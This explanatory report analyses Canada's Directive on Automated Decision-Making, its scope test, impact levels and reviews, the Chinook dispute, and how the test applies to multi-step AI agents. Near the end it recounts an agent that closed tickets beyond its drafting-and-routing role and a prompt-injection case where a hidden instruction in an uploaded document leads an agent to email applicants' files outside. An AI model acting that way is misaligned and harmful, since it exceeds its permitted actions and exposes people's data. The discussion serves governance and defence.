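# Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and what it teaches about governing AI agents

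## What the directive requires and what an AI agent is

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets rules for federal departments that use software to make, or help officials make, decisions about people. A department must assess such a system before launching it, publish the assessment, keep people involved when the stakes are high, and tell those affected how to challenge the result. Jane Philpott, then President of the Treasury Board, launched the directive on 4 March 2019 to guide departments in "the transparent and accountable use of AI" (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians*, 2019).

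The rules suit a system that gives an official an answer, such as a risk score or a recommendation. Departments are now starting to encounter AI agents, which can send a letter or update a record themselves. The government is set to spend $1 billion on adopting AI in departments and services, according to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026), while it cuts the public service by 10 per cent by 2029, which would leave fewer officials to supervise more software if both plans hold.

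### A policy instrument, not a statute

The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets the rules for how the government manages its money, staff and technology. Its administrative arm, the Treasury Board Secretariat (TBS), writes the directive, maintains its assessment tool and advises departments. Macdonald (2025), in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service*, calls the directive a "mandatory policy instrument". Departments have to comply with it, but Parliament never passed it, so the Treasury Board can rewrite it without a bill. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) is a message from the Chief Information Officer telling the heads of departments what had changed and how long they had to adapt.

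Enforcement also stays inside the government. Under the 2023 wording of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), the Treasury Board decided which of the measures allowed by the Financial Administration Act to apply to a department that failed to comply. In its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), TBS proposed dropping this clause, saying it duplicated the Policy on Service and Digital, the broader policy that the directive supports. The proposal therefore looks like an effort to remove repetition rather than weaken enforcement.

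The directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments until 1 April 2020 to comply. It covers systems that a department developed or procured after the 2020 deadline, and older systems only if the department significantly modifies them.

The organisation around the directive is changing. In September 2026 the government announced that a new body, Digital Transformation Canada, will take over "selected functions" of TBS along with other federal technology offices (quoted in Governance Matters, *Implementing AI in Government*, 2026). On 2 October, *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (Government of Canada, 2026) still listed guidance on automated decision-making and on working with AI agents.

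### The two definitions that start the duties

The directive defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative (executive powers that do not come from a statute), and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists examples such as assessing an application for a permit or benefit, judging whether someone may enter Canada, appointing a person to a public service job, and allowing a drug onto the market. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct also counts, although it does not determine the outcome. The directive calls those affected by these decisions "clients", a term that includes businesses and the government's own employees.

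An automated decision system is "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It need not be AI, since hand-written rules can qualify if they stand in for someone's discretion. The word "assists" also covers partial automation, where a system does part of the work of a decision, such as producing a score or a summary, and an official does the rest. Leaving the final step to an official therefore does not exempt a department from the directive.

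### What a department has to do, in order

One example in the scope guide is a tool that reads benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the benefit program, or another senior official whom the department head names, is accountable for the tool.

The department first checks whether the tool is in scope, using a five-part test. It is, since a recommendation is partial automation. The department must also bring in its lawyers while the tool is still a concept, under what is now subsection 6.3.12. (The numbering has moved over the years, which can confuse anyone reading older commentary. The duty to consult lawyers was 6.3.10 in the 2023 text.)

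The team completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) at the start of the design phase. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department is doing to reduce it. The answers produce a score, which determines the system's impact level, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The team answers the questionnaire again shortly before launch to check that the result still describes the system it built.

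Some duties, including legal consultation, testing, monitoring and recourse, are the same at every level, while others increase with the level. Peer review, in which qualified experts examine the system and its AIA, starts at Level II, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. A human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV under both the 2023 text and the amendments TBS proposed in November 2024, which are set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). Both versions also have the same rules on who approves the launch of Level III and IV systems. The 2023 text required no approval for the two lower levels, but the proposal added one.

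| Impact level | Likely effects of the decision | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | System may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister (2024 proposal) |
| II | Moderate; short-term, probably reversible | At least one expert | System may decide alone | Assistant deputy minister (2024 proposal) |
| III | High; ongoing and hard to reverse | At least one expert | A human | Head of the department |
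| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts | A human | Treasury Board |

Under the directive, the department could let the benefit tool approve or deny applications with no officer involved if the tool is rated Level II, but not if it is rated Level III.

Publication comes next and must happen before the system goes into production, meaning before it affects real clients. A pilot that affects even a few clients counts as production. Subsection 6.1.1 requires the department to post the final AIA in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data and records. From Level II up, the department must also publish the peer review or a plain-language summary of it under subsection 6.3.7.

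Once the tool is running, the department should tell applicants that a system is involved and give them an explanation if it turns them down. The department monitors outcomes on a schedule (6.3.2) and reports publicly on how well the system works (6.5.1). It also reviews the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change (6.1.3). In 2024, TBS proposed also requiring a summary of how the system meets the directive, approved by the responsible official and sent to TBS before launch. The tool's October 2025 page cites subsection 6.5.2, the number TBS had given this proposal, among the reporting duties, so the amended directive probably includes it.

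The last requirement is recourse, which means the department must tell clients how they can challenge the decision. The directive points people to whatever appeal or review already exists for the benefit or permit in question, and doesn't set up a tribunal or regulator of its own.

Nearly every step in this sequence depends on someone being able to name the decision in advance. In one part of the AIA, the department describes the administrative decision that the system will make or support, and TBS advises teams to have that information ready before they begin. This is easy for the benefit tool, where the decision is whether the applicant gets the benefit.

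### Four reviews in six years

TBS has reviewed the directive four times. The first review, in 2020-21, strengthened the rules on transparency and quality assurance and clarified the wording. The second, in 2021-22, produced guidelines for interpreting the requirements.

The third review, in 2022-23, extended the directive to the government's internal services, such as hiring, performance management and the security screening of employees. It also required departments to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launching a system. These amendments took effect on 25 April 2023, and existing systems had a year to comply.

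The fourth review ran from 2024 to 2025 and produced the current text, amended in June 2025. In that review, TBS aimed to check compliance more closely and strengthen protections for clients, paying particular attention to human rights and people with disabilities. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* gives June 2026 as a compliance deadline, which would be consistent with the one-year transition of 2023.

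The changes to the directive that TBS put out for comment in November 2024 do not mention AI agents. The word "agents" there refers only to Agents of Parliament, independent officers such as the Auditor General, whom TBS wanted to bring under the directive.

### What TBS means by an AI agent

TBS has dealt with agents separately, in guidance. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* starts by contrasting agentic AI with generative AI, which writes text or makes images in response to a prompt. Agentic AI can attempt to carry out the actions that generative AI may recommend.

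The guide defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals, and that adapt as inputs or circumstances change. Agentic AI is the wider term for a system of one agent or several coordinated ones, which can break a task into parts, use outside tools and "pursue goals over extended periods with limited human supervision". On these definitions, a system is more agentic the longer it can work towards a goal without a person prompting or checking it.

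TBS illustrates the degrees of autonomy with the example of scheduling a meeting. At Level 1, "assistive", the software suggests times when everyone is free, and a person picks one and sends the invitations. Many calendar programs already do this. At Level 2, "semi-autonomous", the system proposes a time and drafts the invitation, then waits for approval. At Level 3, "high autonomy", the user gives a general instruction to set up a meeting with three named colleagues next week, and the system books it using permissions the user has delegated. It logs what it did and notifies the user. At Level 4, "adaptive autonomy", the system keeps monitoring the participants' calendars. When someone's availability changes, it proposes a new time or moves the meeting itself, within limits people have set, and refers exceptions to a person.

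The important change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the software produces something for a person to look at, and nothing happens until that person acts. From Level 3, the software takes state-changing actions, which alter something outside the agent, such as sending a letter, updating a record or closing a file. Level 4 adds a further difficulty because the system can take these actions without a specific request.

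These four levels describe how much the software does by itself. The directive's four impact levels instead measure what is at stake for the client and the risks of the system that handles the case. An agent that rearranges staff meetings on its own is at autonomy Level 4 but will normally have no impact level, since no administrative decision is involved. A simple program that suggests to an officer which visa applications to refuse has little autonomy, yet the department must complete an AIA for it.

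The directive binds departments, while the guide offers them practical direction, including advice on limiting what an agent may do and on reversing its mistakes. The guide also tells anyone considering an agent to consult on whether the directive applies. The directive's duties begin only when a system makes or supports an administrative decision about someone, whether or not the system is an agent.

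That may be enough, because the definitions are broad and much of the work that TBS suggests for agents falls squarely within them, such as checking applications against eligibility rules or recommending an outcome to an official. But a department might also use the meeting scheduler to arrange interviews with benefit applicants. Suppose the agent moves an interview to fit an officer's calendar, the applicant misses the message and does not turn up, and the department closes the file some weeks later. The applicant has lost something that the directive exists to protect. Yet the agent never scored the applicant or recommended anything, and the department may never have listed a change of appointment among its administrative decisions. It is unclear whether duties triggered by a decision can govern an agent whose other actions also affect people.

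## Which systems the directive covers, and the disputes over its limits

The directive's duties apply only once a department concludes that its system is in scope. A system is in scope only if a department uses it, it dates from after April 2020, it plays a part in an administrative decision, it replaces or assists someone's judgment, and it is in production. If any of these conditions is not met, the department does not have to complete an AIA, arrange peer review or notify clients, although the government's rules on privacy, security and information management still apply. TBS suggests that departments consider complying voluntarily in such cases, for example when a system supports policy decisions.

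TBS published its guide to this test in June 2024, five years after the directive took effect, and revised it in June 2025. The main public disputes about scope began before the guide came out.

### Use by a department

The directive uses the definition of "department" in the Financial Administration Act, the statute that governs federal spending. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), it covers about 97 institutions. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) read the scope as deliberately broad but noted that many public bodies fall outside it.

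The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes, is exempt from the directive under its founding statute. Another statute exempts Invest in Canada Hub, an agency that promotes foreign investment. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces, because they do not meet the Act's definition of a department, but it covers National Defence, the department that works alongside them. The directive could therefore apply to software for ranking applicants when National Defence hires a civilian analyst, but not when the Forces use the same software to recruit a soldier.

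The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) cannot close these gaps by editing the directive, because they come from Acts of Parliament. It could, however, remove the exclusion for agents of Parliament, which was in the directive itself. Subsection 9.1.1 of the 2023 text exempted seven offices, including those of the Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer and the Privacy Commissioner. In its fourth review, TBS proposed deleting the subsection to extend the directive's protections and reduce risks to clients and institutions.

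TBS appears to have gone ahead with including agents of Parliament in June 2025. The Government of Canada's original scope guide, from June 2024, stated that they were excluded in full or in part. The version dated 24 June 2025 drops that sentence but keeps the one about the Canada Revenue Agency. An office such as the Auditor General's, which examines how departments manage their technology, would then have the same duties as those departments if it automated a hiring decision.

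The 2023 text allowed agencies and Crown corporations (companies that the government owns) not covered by the directive to adopt its requirements by signing an agreement with TBS. The Government of Canada's proposed amendments of November 2024 replaced this with a line encouraging other agencies to meet the requirements as good practice. This approach is simpler, but agencies lose nothing if they ignore it.

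### Developed or modified after April 2020

The date rule leaves a highly automated tool at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) without an AIA. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* publicly lists IRCC's tools and gives the AIA status of most of them. The list includes software for the electronic travel authorization, which many visitors need before flying to Canada. This software approves eligibility and admissibility and makes the final approval decision on some applications, but IRCC has no AIA for it because it predates the requirement. IRCC did complete an AIA for its temporary emergency travel program for Ukrainians, where software could also give final approval under rules that officers had written.

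An older system loses its exemption if it is significantly modified. TBS's examples are upgrading what the system can analyse, changing the client population it affects, and using it for a related or different service, including by lending it to another department. TBS's list therefore suggests that IRCC would have to complete an AIA if it opened the travel authorization to people from more countries.

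Regular maintenance, security patches, and moving a system unchanged from a department's own computers to the cloud do not count as significant changes. Retraining a model on new data does not count either, provided it does not significantly alter what the system can do. Applying that condition requires some judgment, because a retrained model can treat some applicants differently without gaining any new function.

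### Part of an administrative decision

A system can be in scope at any point in the process that leads to a decision. For example, IRCC's tool for overseas visitor visas approves the eligibility of routine applications, then passes them to an officer, who checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's scope guide, an intermediate determination like this is partial automation, and IRCC completed an AIA for the tool. A system that makes the final decision is also partial automation under the guide if an officer reviews the decision afterwards.

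TBS excludes decisions that do not directly affect a client's rights, interests or privileges. Its examples of work outside the directive include research, program evaluation, brainstorming and drafting documents. It also excludes chatbots that point clients to government websites and software that forwards emails containing certain keywords to an employee.

The definition of an administrative decision is less settled than these examples suggest. The directive defines it as one that "affects" legal rights, privileges or interests. In its guide, TBS widens this to decisions with the potential to affect them, then excludes decisions that do not affect them directly. For example, when an office chooses which stack of permit applications to open first, an applicant could lose a job that starts next month, but only because of the delay. That effect is potential and arguably not direct, so one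 part of the guide covers the choice and the other might exclude it. TBS advises departments to ask their lawyers in doubtful cases.

### Replacing or assisting judgment

TBS asks departments to consider whether a system assists or replaces "human judgment, discretion or critical thought", and in most cases the answer determines whether the directive covers it. People usually apply rules by reasoning about them and considering the context, and a system that replaces or adds to that process is in scope.

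TBS's examples are easiest to understand in pairs. The pairing here is not TBS's, but every example is.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Summarising a client's information for an officer who is determining eligibility | Checking that all mandatory fields on a form contain something |
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the machine has defined | Sorting applications by age or province, under rules set in legislation |
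| Estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent | Calculating a cost from published prices and formulas |
| A chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action | A chatbot that directs clients to government websites |
| Screening résumés to choose who gets an interview | Filtering spam from email |

The file summary is in scope because writing one involves deciding what is relevant. A summary might omit an applicant's letter explaining a gap in employment, and the officer could then refuse the application without knowing about the letter. The software could therefore affect the officer's decision without recommending anything. Checking for empty fields involves no such choice, and TBS treats it as a repetitive clerical task.

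The field check can still cause harm. If the software wrongly treats a completed field as empty, the application may not move to the next step, and the applicant may lose more than they would from a slightly poor summary. But the element concerns judgment, and the seriousness of the consequences comes in later, when the AIA sets the impact level.

Rules written by people can also bring a system into scope. TBS includes systems that rely on criteria which people developed using "their experience, judgment, discretion and critical thought". It excludes those that only implement straightforward criteria from a law or regulation. For example, a program that rejects applicants under 18 is excluded if the regulation clearly sets 18 as the minimum age. But if officers wrote a program to flag applications with features they had noticed tend to cause trouble, it would probably be in scope, however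 simple the code, because it would apply their judgment to each new case.

The directive's definition is broad by international standards. Sookman (2021), in *using privacy laws to regulate automated decision making*, compared it with the definition used by the United Kingdom's privacy regulator, which counts a decision as automated only if no human is involved. A tool that recommends that an officer refuse a benefit would meet only the Canadian definition.

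### In production

The last element exempts systems that have not yet reached real clients. TBS says the exemption is meant to avoid burdening researchers or discouraging departments from exploring new technology. A team can run a system on sample data or in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) without completing the directive's requirements. If the team intends to launch the system later, it must plan for compliance and test the system's safeguards during development.

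TBS has narrowed what "production" means. Under the 2024 guide, a system was in production when it performed its intended purpose on client information in the real world. Under the 2025 guide, it must be in use and affect real clients. The change matters for silent trials, in which a department runs new software on live applications but hides the results from officers and compares them with the officers' own decisions. The older wording could have covered such trials, though TBS also excluded research whose results did not affect clients. The newer wording excludes silent trials more clearly, which seems sensible because they are a good way to find errors before they hurt anyone.

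National security systems are excluded separately, under section 6.3 of the Policy on Service and Digital. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) still wants departments that use such systems for administrative decisions to meet every requirement they can without injuring national security. It notes that departments can sometimes publish an AIA, because the questionnaire avoids sensitive details. TBS describes its direction here as evolving and, according to a notice in its *Guideline on Service and Digital*, is reviewing the whole family of policies to which section 6.3 belongs.

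A department can also seek an exception for a system that meets all five elements. The department must identify the requirement it cannot meet and explain why. The responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer must both approve the request before it goes to the Government of Canada's Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a central committee on technology.

### The 2021 internal review and AI in hiring

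Two years after the directive took effect, the government's own reviewers thought it covered too little. They set out this view in a 12-page working draft dated 30 March 2021. TBS had not published the draft when Reevely (2021) reported its contents that October in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk ‘damaging public trust’*, after an access-to-information request.

At the time, the directive applied only to decisions affecting members of the public. It did not cover hiring, promotions, performance reviews or security monitoring in government buildings. The reviewers argued that this risked damaging public trust in the government's ability to balance innovation and responsibility. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Reevely that she had seen the problem from the beginning. She saw no sense in requiring fairness and governance for services to people outside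 government but not when the government used the same kind of tool on its own staff.

The narrower scope had some logic. Pushor Mitchell's *Are Decision-Makers Being Replaced with AI?* (2024) describes the directive as originally an attempt to improve the delivery of services, and hiring is not a service to the public. But a job applicant may well be a member of the public, and rejection by an unreliable screening tool can harm that person as much as a refused permit.

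The reviewers' main example was National Defence. *The Globe and Mail* had reported in early 2021 that the department was moving to use two AI services to help find applicants for a diversity recruitment campaign. Because the directive did not cover hiring, National Defence did not need an AIA for either service. The reviewers warned that biases, high error rates and opaque outputs could undermine fair hiring and the government's commitment to a diverse workforce. They were especially wary of software said to read emotions from a candidate's face or body language.

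The reviewers also criticized the directive on points other than its scope. It required good training data but did not explicitly require departments to test the model itself for bias. It also did not specify what should happen to scores and recommendations that turned out to be unfair, or whether the government should own the outputs of a vendor's tool. For the longer term, the reviewers raised police use of AI and whether to place controls on experiments.

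TBS neither accepted nor rejected the criticism at the time. Its spokesperson, Martin Potvin, told Reevely that it was still exploring the issues in the draft so that the directive would adapt to changing risks. Scassa welcomed the push for a wider scope but criticized the reviewers for studying the directive's text without asking how it worked in practice, when departments had completed only two assessments. That criticism seems right. The reviewers could show that hiring tools lay outside the rules, but without studying the rules in practice they could not show that the rules would have improved those tools.

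### The extension to internal services in 2023

During its third review, TBS came to agree with the reviewers about hiring. In spring 2022, a Government of Canada consultation document listed the directive's "external focus" as a key issue because the directive left out automated decisions about federal employees. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, described scope as one of the directive's challenges and made recommendations about it. By the fall, a second consultation document referred to gaps and "blind spots" that limited the directive's effectiveness as departments automated more services.

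The Chief Information Officer announced the directive's extension to internal services on 26 April 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Policy on Service and Digital Announcements*. Departments had until 25 October 2023 to make new systems comply, half the time they had for existing ones.

The 2023 text also addressed two other complaints from 2021. Departments now had to test a system's underlying model for unintended bias, as well as its data. They also had to keep the data a system generated traceable and follow the government's rules on retaining and disposing of it. These data requirements give a department a basis for dealing with bad scores after it discovers them, though they don't settle who owns a vendor's outputs.

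TBS now uses a résumé-screening tool that picks candidates for interview as a standard example of a system in scope. National Defence would therefore have to assess its recruitment services if they filtered applicants. If they only found promising people and invited them to apply, it would be less clear whether the directive covered them, because no one has made a decision about a candidate at that stage.

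### The Chinook dispute

Chinook is a Microsoft Excel-based tool that IRCC developed for processing applications from temporary residents, such as visitors and students. It gathers an applicant's information from IRCC's main database into one view, so officers do not have to click through several slow screens. IRCC has long maintained that Chinook makes no decisions, but it is harder to determine whether the tool assists officers in making them.

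IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing note for the House of Commons immigration committee, says that Chinook uses no AI or advanced analytics and has no built-in decision-making algorithms. According to the note, Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions, and officers still review what applicants submit. A sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18 to 30 per cent, which IRCC attributes to less time waiting for systems and faster review of each application. IRCC denies that the reviews are less thorough.

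Much of this is irrelevant, since the directive also covers systems without AI and decisions that an officer completes. IRCC's stronger argument is that Chinook only displays information. TBS counts a system that "provides information to an officer" as partial automation, and one of its examples is a tool that presents information from multiple sources. But Chinook draws on a single database, and combining several screens into one spreadsheet requires little judgment. IRCC would have a reasonable case if Chinook did nothing else.

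One Chinook module lets officers enter indicators and keywords that alert colleagues to a trend or a particular concern in an application. Keywords can also mark something positive, such as a wedding or conference that may call for faster processing. IRCC stresses that experienced officers create these indicators, not Chinook. Yet TBS specifically includes in the directive's scope systems that rely on criteria people developed from their experience and judgment. A warning may affect how closely an officer reads a file, and in that sense the module assists judgment.

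IRCC has slightly changed its description of the module. IRCC's *CIMM* (2022) specified that officers did not use risk indicators to sort visa applications. The February 2024 note leaves out that assurance. One missing phrase is not enough to show that the practice changed, and outsiders have little means of checking. IRCC withholds keywords connected to investigations and risk profiles because it says releasing them could encourage fraud, and it does not track the use of indicators across the department. Without department-wide figures, it is hard to tell whether flagged applicants are refused more often than similar applicants without a flag.

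Lawyers disagree about how much Chinook matters, though not all of them treat this as a question about the directive. Pushor Mitchell placed it among "periphery processes and not the actual decisions", which is close to IRCC's view. BCF (2024), another law firm, raised the possibility of bias and argued that IRCC must document and audit all decisions made with Chinook. Doing so would meet much of what the directive requires, whether or not the directive applies. Will Tao's law thesis, *Fair process* (2025), looks more broadly at how IRCC's automated systems change the way decisions are made, and what this means for courts that review them.

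Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, urge precision because commentators often discuss Chinook together with AI, although IRCC describes it as a display tool. They also write that it helps officers organise files and prepare reasons, which applicants rely on to understand and challenge a refusal. IRCC cites *Haghshenas*, a Federal Court ruling that an officer's use of Chinook is irrelevant and that the question is whether the decision is reasonable. That question is separate from whether the department had to complete an AIA for the tool.

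The House of Commons immigration committee tabled a report on fairness in immigration decisions on 16 November 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Government Response to the Twelfth Report*. In Recommendation 19, reproduced on km4s.ca, the committee called for a mandatory independent assessment of Chinook by IT security experts and more openness about AIAs. It also wanted the government to study Britain and the Netherlands, which had suspended algorithmic systems over discriminatory biases.

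IRCC responded by starting an AIA for Chinook. In *CIMM* (2023), dated October, IRCC expected to finish it that fall. The February 2024 note repeated that date, which had already passed. In June 2026, IRCC's list of tools still showed an AIA "in progress" for a processing aid that puts application information into one spreadsheet, a description that matches Chinook. IRCC presents the assessment as additional oversight that the committee recommended, so IRCC could complete it without conceding that the directive applies.

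Under TBS's test, the indicator module probably puts Chinook in scope, unless the tool is old enough for the date rule to exempt it. IRCC does not claim this exemption in these notes. It was moving Chinook from Excel to the cloud, and a redesign that changed how the tool worked could end any exemption.

### Whether "assists judgment" is too vague

Almost any office software helps someone think, so a sceptic could argue that departments will never apply the word "assists" consistently. TBS lent this some support when it conceded in its spring 2022 consultation document that the language framing the scope "requires clarification".

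The 2021 reviewers also read the directive much more narrowly than TBS does now. According to Reevely, their draft treated algorithms that only decide what information officials see as outside the rules. They thought the directive would not have covered Clearview AI's facial recognition tool, which Canadian police had used, because the tool itself made no decisions. Yet the definition already included technology that "assists" human judgment, as Sookman's April 2021 article shows. Today TBS puts both file summaries and facial recognition that singles people out for extra scrutiny in scope. Part of the difference may come from the 2023 text, which covers any system used to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client".

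The guide answers the strongest form of the claim well. A department that reads it should easily be able to tell whether the directive covers a fraud score, a résumé filter or a spam filter. The guide also offers a workable test for unfamiliar tools, which is whether a person doing the same task would have to use discretion. This test helps limit the guide's broadest phrase, about providing information to an officer, which would otherwise cover every database the government owns.

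It is still unclear when the directive covers tools that sort applications. TBS includes sorting by complexity under machine-defined criteria and excludes sorting under rules set in legislation, but many tools use neither. On IRCC's list, six tools assign applications to officers using only rules that officers wrote. IRCC marks an AIA as "not required" for four of them, including the one for study permits. It did complete an AIA for the tool that sorts privately sponsored refugee applications, which it describes as part of an automated decision-making model. Leaving those four unassessed may be correct if their rules only balance workloads, but the guide's language about human experience and judgment suggests they should be assessed if the rules reflect officers' sense of which cases look difficult or suspicious. IRCC says only that the rules rely on "file properties", which is not enough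 to determine which kind they are.

IRCC also justifies its list with a narrower test than TBS's, considering an AIA unnecessary for tools that do not "recommend or make" an administrative decision. That phrase probably comes from the directive's wording before 2023. The test would exclude a file summary, which TBS includes, and IRCC was still using it two years after TBS published the guide. At least some of the inconsistency therefore comes from a department applying its own version of the test rather than from the word "assists". More examples from TBS would help departments classify tools and AI agents that combine several tasks in one run, but not where a department relies on a different test.

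## How the scope test treats a system that acts in many steps

The Government of Canada's guide to agentic AI tells departments to ask whether the directive applies to an agent before they design it. TBS does not work out the answer for any particular agent, and most of the examples in its scope guide are tools that do one thing, such as a résumé filter or a fraud score. An agent may take eight steps on the same application. If a separate tool performed each step, some of those tools would be in scope and others would not.

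### A benefits agent in eight steps

Suppose a department buys an agent to handle applications for a benefit and runs it on real applicants. Three of the five elements of the scope test are then easy to assess, and the harder two are those about administrative decisions and human judgment. The table classifies each step as if a separate tool performed it. The classifications follow the examples in the Government of Canada's scope guide, but they are not TBS's own.

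| Step | In scope on its own? | Reason | State-changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the application | Unclear | Copying text is clerical, but interpreting an answer takes judgment | No |
| 2. Checks required fields | No | TBS lists this as a clerical task | No |
| 3. Retrieves records from other systems | Probably | TBS includes presenting information from several sources to an officer | No |
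| 4. Asks the applicant for a missing document | Unclear | TBS gives no example of writing to applicants about their files | Yes |
| 5. Summarises the file | Yes | TBS lists summaries that help officers determine eligibility | No |
| 6. Scores and routes the file | Yes | TBS lists scores, and sorting by machine-defined criteria | Yes |
| 7. Recommends an outcome | Yes | TBS lists recommendations to approve or deny a benefit | No |
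| 8. Sends the letter and closes the file | Unclear | Clerical if an officer has decided; otherwise the agent decides | Yes |

TBS suggests using agents for much of this work, including passing borderline cases straight to a person. It does not suggest them for steps 4 and 8, where the agent writes to the applicant and issues the result.

An agent that reads an application may have to interpret it, because applicants do not always answer the question on the form. Someone who has separated from a spouse might write two sentences under "marital status" instead of ticking a box. If the agent records that person as single, it has assessed the applicant's information, and TBS treats that assessment as part of an administrative decision. Retrieval can involve similar guesses. Looking up a client number takes no judgment, but if records in different systems do not share a number, the agent might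 have to infer that J. Tremblay and Jeanne Tremblay are the same person. TBS includes this approximate, or "fuzzy", matching in the directive's scope when the result goes to an officer.

Step 4 is harder to classify. If a regulation requires a birth certificate and the applicant has not sent one, asking for it is close to clerical. But if the agent finds a bank statement unconvincing, asks for a better one and sets a ten-day deadline, it has used discretion without yet deciding anything about the benefit. An applicant who never sees the request could still lose the benefit.

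Routing is an easier case, and a British example shows why it belongs in scope. Between 2015 and 2020, the UK Home Office used a "visa streaming" tool that sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. According to *When is a decision automated*, officials then scrutinised applicants more or less closely depending on their level. A tool like this can influence who gets a visa even if an official makes every decision.

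Whether the agent makes a decision at step 8, when it sends the letter, depends on what happened earlier. If an officer has already refused the benefit, the agent is only carrying out that decision. If no officer has looked at the file, the agent has made the decision itself, and TBS would call this full automation. The wording of the letter also matters. Applicants use the reasons in it to decide whether to appeal, so an agent that writes those reasons is doing more than clerical work.

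In steps 4, 6 and 8, the agent contacts someone, moves a file or ends a case. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) uses state-changing actions like these to distinguish agents from conversational assistants, because errors in them can spread into records, workflows and later decisions. In its formal model, an agent can use a tool, send a message or produce text. A tool action and the current state of the environment together determine the probabilities of the next state. The model does not give messages this effect, which seems wrong for benefits work, where a message to an applicant can start a deadline.

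The scope test clearly covers only one of these three steps. Step 6 is in scope because scoring takes judgment, whether or not the agent then moves the file.

### Judging a step, a sequence or the whole system

TBS's wording covers support at any point in the process, including one decision in a series that contributes to the final one. This is broader than judging each step separately, which would apply the directive to steps 5, 6 and 7, probably to step 3, and perhaps to nothing else. Since the duties apply to the system, one qualifying step is probably enough to cover the whole agent. The department would then need an AIA for the agent, not just for its recommendation.

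This also fits TBS's stated intent. Until 2023, the directive covered systems used to "recommend or make" a decision. TBS explained in the Government of Canada's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments* that "recommend" obscured its intent to include any automated system that influences the decision-making process.

A department could try to avoid this result by describing the agent as eight separate tools, because the directive does not say where one system ends and the next begins. The 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat applied to "any system, tool, or statistical model" used for a decision or related assessment. The Government of Canada's November 2024 proposal replaced these words with "any automated decision system in production". That wording makes it a little harder to treat a component separately, but a department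 could still argue that its field checker and its scoring model are different systems.

Judging steps separately also makes errors harder to trace. Suppose the agent retrieves the wrong Tremblay's record in step 3, and that record shows an unpaid debt to the government. The summary mentions the debt, the score rises, and the agent sends the file to a fraud queue and recommends refusal. Each later step may work as designed. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that an early step's output becomes part of the context for later ones, so what a step means for governance depends on what happened before it.

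The department could instead apply the scope test to the whole sequence of steps that one application goes through until the applicant receives a result, however many tools are involved. This would stop a department from avoiding the directive by splitting up the agent. IRCC seems to have done something similar when it completed an AIA for the tool that sorts privately sponsored refugee applications. But judging by sequence would not cover what an agent does outside any application.

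Judging the whole system would cover those actions too, but it could be excessive for a general-purpose assistant. If an employee uses one assistant to summarise benefit files and book meeting rooms, there is little reason to examine the bookings as closely as the summaries. It is probably best to use the sequence to decide whether the directive applies, then assess the whole system, concentrating on the actions that can affect applicants. TBS's guidance allows this reading but does not state it explicitly.

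### Three harder cases

In TBS's first case study, an agent that should only have drafted replies to service requests and routed them also began closing tickets during a surge in requests. The ticketing system could automatically mark a ticket as resolved after certain reply or routing actions unless someone had prevented it. Some clients received incomplete service, and employees had to reopen their cases.

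If the tickets came from the department's own staff, the directive could still apply, since it has covered employees since 2023, but much would depend on what the tickets were about. Closing a request to fix a printer affects nobody's legal rights, but closing a request to correct missing pay might, and the employee could reasonably say that the department had refused it. Yet an administrative decision has to come from an authorised official, and no official decided to close these tickets. The agent set off an automatic feature of the software without assessing the employee.

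TBS does not mention the directive in its account of the case. It relies on limiting what the agent can do and letting employees reopen tickets easily. The November 2024 proposal would have required departments to record complaints and "unexpected impacts" and use them to correct problems. That duty would suit this kind of failure well, but it would apply only to systems already in scope.

An agent that performs only step 2 checks forms for empty fields, so on its own it is out of scope. If someone uploads a document containing a hidden instruction, an attack called prompt injection, the agent might follow it and email other applicants' files to an outside address. TBS's second case study describes a similar failure in an agent that scans documents. The leak could hurt people more than a delayed benefit would, even though nobody has made a decision about them.

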